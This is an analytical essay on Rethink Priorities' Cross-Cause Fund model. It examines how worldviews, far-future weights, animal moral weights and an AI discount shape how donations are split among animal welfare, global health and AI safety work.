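Rethink Priorities gives three reasons for the large share going to animals: there are very many of them, some projects help them cheaply, and the effects are easier to observe than those of work on catastrophic risks. The animal funds don't take everything, partly because they run out of good opportunities sooner than the global health funds do. The organization also warns donors not to read the result as "we know the right split to the nearest percent", since many nearby splits are probably just as defensible. It publishes exact percentages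 because a fund has to allocate every dollar.

### Effects after 500 years

A commenter named Clara asked whether the model is very sensitive to the weight on effects after 500 years, and Duffy confirmed that it can be. If humanity survives, most of the people who benefit will live in that period, so any weight meaningfully above zero gives the catastrophic-risk funds enormous scores.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the problem. Suppose a fixed sum does 50 units of good if spent on malaria nets and 80 if spent on hen campaigns, all of it within a century. The same sum spent on AI safety does 20 units within a century and another 10 million units after 500 years.

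| Weight on effects after 500 years | Malaria nets | Hen campaigns | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.01% | 50 | 80 | 1,020 |
| 1% | 50 | 80 | 100,020 |

AI safety ranks above hens once the weight on the far future exceeds six in a million. Nobody can intuitively tell a weight of five in a million from one of seven, so within a single worldview the practical choice is between ignoring the far future and letting it determine the whole decision.

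The fund avoids that choice by using 14 worldviews. Five of them, with 30% of the total credence, give no weight to anything more than 100 years away. Suppose the other 70% all went to the worldview in the bottom row. If the budget were split in proportion to credence, hens would get 30% and AI safety 70%. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness would instead give AI safety the whole budget, by about 70,020 to 80. The five worldviews therefore protect funding for other causes only if the aggregation method keeps one worldview's huge numbers from outweighing all the others. Rethink Priorities says it favours bargaining methods for this kind of reason.

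Catastrophic risks received far less than 70% at launch, so those five worldviews cannot be the only thing that limited their share. Duffy pointed to attitudes to risk. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of adding 1,000 units of value to the far future and a 40% chance of removing 1,000. Its expected value is plus 200. If harms count double, its score is 600 minus 800, or minus 200, and giving the far future more weight lowers the score further. Caring about future generations can therefore give a cautious donor a reason not to fund AI projects that they suspect could backfire.

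The 10 million in the example also depends on an assumption about how risk changes over time. The model mostly follows the *time of perils* view, which holds that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and will face a lower risk if it survives. As Muñoz Morán had found, the far future adds much less to the case for AI safety if the risk stays constant. Duffy conceded that the real future may not follow the assumed path at all, because the risk could stay flat or rise and fall many times. She said she chose this view because it made the calculation manageable and represented the field in a way that people who work in it would consider fair.

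The second reason is a courtesy to the field and provides no evidence that the danger will pass. The assumption raises AI safety's scores, so a more sceptical forecast would probably reduce its share further.

Duffy also thought a single weight for everything after 500 years was too crude, since the 501st year is much easier to foresee than the millionth. She wanted to separate people who cannot predict far-off effects from people who care less about those not yet born. Rethink Priorities partly addresses this in the revised model, which now has two factors for each period. One is for the chance that effects fade or that the future is smaller than assumed, and the other is for the chance that nobody can tell whether the effects are good or bad.

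Grilo found the treatment of uncertainty inconsistent because the model includes effects centuries away but leaves out how cage-free campaigns affect ants and termites, whose numbers change when farms need more or less land for feed. Duffy answered that researchers have frameworks for modelling extinction risk and broadly agree that extinction would be bad, while nobody knows whether the effect on soil animals is good or bad. Laing would have left out both the far-future effects and the effects on soil animals. Duffy's distinction is reasonable for deciding what to model first, but it doesn't make the far-future estimates more reliable, and she accepted that people could reasonably set them to zero.

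### How little a shrimp can count

Grilo also complained about the Donor Compass, a quiz that runs the model on a user's own answers. For animals, the lowest preset above zero counts a shrimp's welfare at 0.1% of a human's. Grilo thought a figure proportional to the number of neurons would also be reasonable, and a shrimp has about a millionth as many as a human. He said that he, Laing and the philosopher William MacAskill all put shrimp far below 0.1% but above zero, so none of the presets fitted their views.

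The gap between those two figures is large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose $1,000 spares shrimp 10,000 years of suffering. At 0.1%, that equals ten human years, about as many as $1,000 buys through malaria nets at GiveWell's past estimate of $100 per year. At one in a million, it equals a hundredth of a human year, and nets are a thousand times better.

Davis replied that the presets were a simplification made after feedback from early testers, and that the team might have to adjust them. He advised people with detailed opinions about animals to use the tool's advanced mode. Grilo answered that the presets themselves should cover the range of reasonable disagreement. Grilo's argument is stronger, because most users of a short quiz will not go on to the advanced mode. One commenter who tried the advanced mode described a raw spreadsheet with unexplained terms such as "Lexicographic Maximin".

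The complaint does not show that the fund's own split is wrong. The fund uses the 14 worldviews instead of the quiz presets, and Duffy said the worldviews cover a wide range of animal weights. But the organization lists invertebrate weights among the inputs where a small change can shift a lot of money, so it matters how low that range goes.

The revised model handles one part of the problem better by separating the probability that an animal's welfare matters at all from how much it matters if it does. A 50% chance that a chicken feels as much pain as a human has the same expected value as certainty that it feels half as much, but only the first involves risk. Under a risk-averse worldview, the model can now give animal projects less value because of that risk, as it does for AI projects with a small chance of a large payoff.

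### Who chose the numbers

Laing accepted that the work was of high quality but worried about the makeup of the team. He had asked the AI model Claude to rank the researchers' interests from their public work. By his account, half of the team had been strong advocates for animals, and nobody had a special interest in global health. He also noted that Davis had once managed grants for the EA Animal Welfare Fund, and that a former Rethink Priorities researcher now worked at the Lead Exposure Action Fund. Because the model involved perhaps hundreds of subjective decisions, he thought a team with more varied starting opinions would have been safer. Even so, he believed that effective altruists should give far more to animal charities than they do.

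Davis answered that he knew of no organization in effective altruism that was unbiased on this question, including his own, and that his organization published its assumptions for this reason. He said that Laing had listed the wrong people. The project's leader, Carmen van Schoubroeck, had begun her career in effective altruism as a global health researcher, and the organization's global health staff had commented on the model. He also disputed Laing's method, arguing that if many of GiveWell's staff had worked on malaria, that would be weak evidence of bias in its malaria recommendations, since GiveWell might have hired them because malaria matters. People from each of the three cause areas had told him that the team was too friendly to one or both of the others. He asked Laing to name a specific number that was wrong.

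Laing's list was an understandable mistake. He had taken the names from the Worldview Investigations Team's page, which the fund's website linked to, and Rethink Priorities states that the project team comes mostly from that group and one other. He thought it unfair to have to find an error in the model before he could ask about its makers. He pointed out that economists as able as Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman often reached opposite conclusions. No other group does comparable work, so donors have no other model to compare with this one.

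Davis's request works well for an input such as the weight of a chicken, which anyone can look up and dispute, but less well for choices whose effects are hard to trace, such as the aggregation methods. Davis argued that this opacity makes it hard for staff to bias the result, because they can't foresee what a change will do. It also makes accidental bias hard for outsiders to find. Rethink Priorities has promised a detailed sensitivity analysis showing how much the split moves when each input changes, which would give critics like Laing specific numbers to argue about.

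## The dispute over whether AI should take a larger share

Many people who put AI safety first would say that Davis's doubts about moral theory don't address their main reason, which is that they expect AI to transform the world soon. That might make work on malaria or factory farming moot, either because AI solves those problems or because it kills everyone. If a catastrophe is likely within decades, preventing it could be the best use of money even for a donor who ignores future generations and refuses to bet on tiny probabilities. Davis left such beliefs about AI out of the 2025 essay, and they make the strongest case against him.

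Neither David Kristoffersson nor Michael Dickens was replying to Davis. Kristoffersson made the point about a catastrophe within decades in reply to someone else's comment, and Dickens took an AI-first view of where to donate in 2025.

### Counting only people alive today

If there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a few decades, that amounts to 800 million expected deaths among the eight billion people alive today, which is alarming even without counting future generations. But this figure only measures the size of the problem, and a donor also needs to know how much a donation would reduce it.

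If a billion dollars of AI safety work lowers the risk by one basis point, from 10% to 9.99%, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Assuming each person saved lives another 40 years, a year of life costs about $31, compared with GiveWell's past estimate of about $100 for malaria nets. That makes AI safety about three times as cost-effective. But the estimates behind the CURVE series ranged from 0.1 to 10 basis points. At 0.1, a year of life costs over $300, which makes nets more cost-effective, while at 10 it costs about $3, which makes AI safety more than thirty times as cost-effective as nets.

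This calculation leaves out projects that fail or backfire, which Duffy's 2023 estimates included. In those estimates, campaigns for hens matched or beat existential risk work. So on the near-term argument, AI safety work can beat malaria nets if it is effective enough, but it can beat hen campaigns only if hens also have a low moral weight.

The problem of small probabilities also remains. At one basis point per billion dollars, spending a billion dollars has a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing the catastrophe. Rethink Priorities describes one attitude to risk in the Cross-Cause Fund's model under which the best 2.5% of simulated outcomes are discounted and the rest count in full. If an AI project succeeds in 2% of simulations and otherwise does nothing, all of its successes are discounted, but if it succeeds in 10%, three quarters of them count in full. The organization calls the 2.5% threshold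 a judgment call, and a different threshold would have changed the results.

Rethink Priorities gives donors three reasons why AI doesn't get the whole fund: many AI projects are speculative, other charities help people who are suffering now, and even a little risk aversion favours spreading the money. The second reason is weak against the near-term argument, because an AI catastrophe would kill those same people. The third holds only for some kinds of risk aversion. That leaves doubt about whether the projects work, which is more a question of evidence than of moral philosophy.

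### Does AI make other work pointless?

In an essay separate from Davis's own writing, Clatterbuck and colleagues at Rethink Priorities examined the argument that AI will make other work moot. They considered three ways AI could undercut other causes and found none strong enough to justify dismissing whole fields.

In the hopeful version, a well-behaved superintelligence solves the problems that charities work on now. The essay answers that even if this happens in five years, the good that charities do until then still counts. The obstacle may also be something other than a lack of intelligence. Good HIV drugs already exist, but political decisions in the United States have cut off the money and clinics that deliver them. Cheap cultured meat would still need factories and willing customers, and meat companies will also have AI to protect their business. Malaria is a better candidate for an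 AI solution because no industry will use AI to oppose it. The essay adds that if AI is going to solve everything, it might solve AI safety as well.

One argument for giving AI a larger share is that if AI kills everyone, nothing else will have mattered. Davis replies that a nuclear war could have the same effect, yet few people think the world should stop all other work to prevent one. He cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk over the next century, which are 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons. At those odds, other work keeps its value in about 90% of futures.

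The last version is that AI will change the world so unpredictably that donors should save their money until things settle. The authors answer that the same unpredictability affects AI projects, and that a field that stops work loses its experts. Rethink Priorities takes the financial case for waiting more seriously. It thinks AI could plausibly become transformative within a decade, and that possible investment returns and new opportunities might justify saving a decent proportion of one's money. But its rule of thumb for donors concerned about AI safety is to give more now.

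These replies counter the claim that other causes are useless, but they don't address what one commenter called the main argument, a simpler claim that AI matters so much that it outweighs other worthwhile work. Clatterbuck replied that the essay had deliberately addressed a narrower question, and doubted that AI always outweighs everything else. The commenter was also sceptical that any project looks much better because of AI. The authors' best example was restricting the ingredients of biological weapons, which becomes more valuable if AI helps more people learn how to make them. That is a good reason to fund biosecurity, but not bed nets or hen welfare.

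On factory farming, a commenter argued that AI could design efficient meat substitutes and that investors could then build many factories at once, perhaps within a couple of years. The authors accepted that building capacity was a weak part of the essay's argument and put more weight on laws and on what people are willing to eat.

Another commenter proposed a moderate position, in which AI lowers the value of other causes by 50% to 90%. The authors agreed that AI could substantially reduce the value of many projects, but they didn't want to replace one blanket rule with a milder one, because AI might raise the value of other projects. The Cross-Cause Fund nevertheless launched with a milder blanket rule.

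### The 40% cut

In its launch announcement, Rethink Priorities tied this rule, the AI discount, to the chance of a near-term AI catastrophe. Under a worldview with a 20% chance of catastrophe, the score of every fund outside AI safety falls by 20%. Chris, the commenter who objected to giving animal welfare 46% of the money "given AI progress", asked whether the discount also covered the possibility that AI transforms the world and leaves today's charities with nothing useful to do.

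Davis answered that it did. The model applied a 40% cut, which he thought large enough to cover extinction and every other way in which AI might reduce the effect of non-AI work. This definition is broader than the announcement's, under which a 40% cut implies a 40% chance of catastrophe, four times Ord's estimate for the whole century. With Davis's definition, the same cut could mean a 15% chance of extinction plus a loss of about 29% of the work's value if humanity survives (0.85 × 0.71 ≈ 0.6).

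Chris asked where the number came from. Davis said it was "definitely an approximation, not based on a rigorous underlying model". He had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI labs, what discount seemed right, and combined their answers with his own judgment. This input therefore relies on intuition, which the model is meant to replace with explicit reasoning, though Davis was open about this.

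He also argued that a gift to an animal fund doesn't commit anyone to today's projects. The funds know about AI and can change what they pay for, and AI might help them, for instance by making it much cheaper to monitor conditions on farms. Chris suspected that organizations change much more slowly than this suggests. The launch split was based on what the funds supported at the time, so any gain from adapting would be extra.

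### Why a 90% cut changes so little

Davis's main defence was that the exact size of the discount hardly matters. He reported that raising it to 90% leaves animal welfare's share about the same, gives AI safety little more, and gives catastrophic risks as a whole less. He explained that making everything else less cost-effective doesn't make people with a cautious worldview any more willing to back work that is unlikely to succeed.

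In an invented example, a fixed sum spent on hens is certain to do 50 units of good. The same sum spent on AI safety has a 1% chance of doing 10,000 units and otherwise does nothing. One worldview uses expected value. The other penalizes long shots by squaring the probability, as in the version of Buchak's rule described earlier, so AI safety scores 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1.

| Cut to non-AI work | Hens (both worldviews) | AI safety (expected value) | AI safety (averse to long shots) |
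|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 1 |
| 40% | 30 | 100 | 1 |
| 90% | 5 | 100 | 1 |

A 90% cut doesn't change the ranking under either worldview. AI safety ranks above hens under the expected-value worldview even without a cut, and hens rank above AI safety under the cautious one until the cut passes 98%. If the budget is split by credence and the cautious worldview has 60%, AI safety gets 40% with or without the 90% cut.

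But the example also shows why Davis's test is less reassuring than it sounds. AI safety's share stays at 40% because someone gave the cautious worldview 60% of the credence. If that worldview got 30% instead, AI safety would get 70% with the same discount. Rethink Priorities says that attitudes to risk, animal weights and beliefs about whether anyone can foresee far-off effects matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness. Davis held these important inputs fixed and varied only the discount, which matters little.

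A larger problem is that the discount covers only half of the case for AI. It lowers the value of other work in case AI makes that work moot, but leaves AI safety's own score unchanged. Someone who thinks catastrophe is close and preventable would raise that score too. Suppose they put the project's chance of success at 10% instead of 1%. The cautious worldview would then score it at 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, double the undiscounted score for hens. Raising the estimated chance of success tenfold does what cutting the value of all other work by 90% could not. Davis answered Chris's question, which was about other work becoming moot, but his answer doesn't settle whether AI safety outweighs the rest.

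The fall in the total for catastrophic risks is more surprising. Davis thought it likely happened because the discount also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. That can't be the whole explanation, because a uniform cut reduces the scores for biosecurity and hens by the same factor, while AI safety's score rises relative to both. If each worldview spent its own share on the funds it scored highest, money could move from hens or biosecurity to AI safety, but never from biosecurity to hens, so the total for catastrophic risks could only rise or stay level. The drop probably comes from the way the model combines worldviews, which Davis also mentioned as a factor. Donors would need to see how the results changed under each aggregation method to know whether there is a good reason for the drop.

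### One number for every kind of work

A blanket discount also doesn't account for when the benefits arrive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI makes other work moot within five years, and a 60% chance within fifteen. A campaign whose benefits all come in the first five years keeps at least 90% of its expected value, while a research project whose benefits come only after fifteen years keeps 40%. The blanket 40% discount leaves both with 60%, which undervalues the campaign and overvalues the research.

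How AI makes the work moot also matters. Suppose a net saves a small child who would then live another 60 years. If AI kills everyone in ten years, the net has added ten years of life instead of 60. If AI helps to eradicate malaria in ten years, the child still gets all 60, and only nets bought after that become unnecessary. A commenter on the short-timelines essay argued that nets last only about three years, so AI would have to change the world very soon to affect the case for buying them.

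To improve the input, Davis suggested a formal survey or a Delphi panel, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the others' answers. He suspected, without much confidence, that changing the structure of the discount would matter more than finding a better number. The model should separate a smaller effect from a smaller chance of any effect, for different time periods. In the example above, a 40% cut could mean that hens get 30 units for certain or that they have a 60% chance of getting 50. The expected value is 30 either way, but under the cautious worldview, the certain benefit scores 30 and the gamble scores 18.

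Davis could also imagine separate discounts for biosecurity and nuclear weapons. Chris had suggested that biosecurity workers could switch to new problems more easily than animal welfare workers. Davis agreed that this was possible and added a stronger reason. Some AI disasters could involve engineered diseases, so protective equipment that works against a pandemic also reduces the danger from AI. There seems little reason to apply the same discount to such work as to hen campaigns.

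By mid-November 2026, Rethink Priorities had replaced the blanket discount with the revised model's adjustment for each fund, and the model now handles extinction separately. These changes address much of the criticism made by Chris and in the essay. Davis's result with the 90% cut comes from the model as it stood in May and may not hold for the new one.

The promised sensitivity analysis would help show which disagreements about AI most affect where money goes. In May, Duffy said the team would release it soon, but six months later Rethink Priorities was still preparing it. Donors can try their own assumptions in the Donor Compass, but identifying those disagreements one run at a time is slow.

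### Davis's support for AI work

Davis supports work on AI, though he doubts that it should rank first. He wrote that when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy left Rethink Priorities, both sides thought they could have more impact apart. He wanted a new AI team because plenty of useful work, such as research on how to navigate transformative AI, falls outside the institute's focus on policy in Washington. In the fund discussion, he mentioned that he had incubated and supported many AI projects.

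Rethink Priorities' plans for 2026, set out in its *2025 results*, include helping institutions steer transformative AI towards good outcomes, research on digital minds, and a technical project on AI systems' own attitudes to risk. The organization also planned to prepare advice on how to allocate new philanthropic money entering effective altruism. If that money is large, the advice could affect AI safety far more than the fund's first payout did.

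Davis's co-founder, Peter Wildeford, put more emphasis on AI and called AI risk work underfunded while the two were still running the organization together. Rethink Priorities announced that he stayed on as an adviser to the institute after giving up that post. Davis's and Wildeford's positions are compatible, because a cause can deserve more money without being the best use of every dollar, but they lead to different choices about what to work on.

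Davis has not said what share of all effective altruist money AI should receive. The fund's percentages don't give that share, because they apply to the next $200 million, given what other donors already pay for. Some of those donors are moving towards AI. In August 2026 EA Funds, which runs pooled funds for effective altruists, launched a Transformative AI Fund to succeed its broader Long-Term Future Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Funds*. If enough money follows, the best AI projects will be fully funded and the next dollar will do less good there. A donor could then believe that AI should get most of the total and still give the next dollar to help hens.
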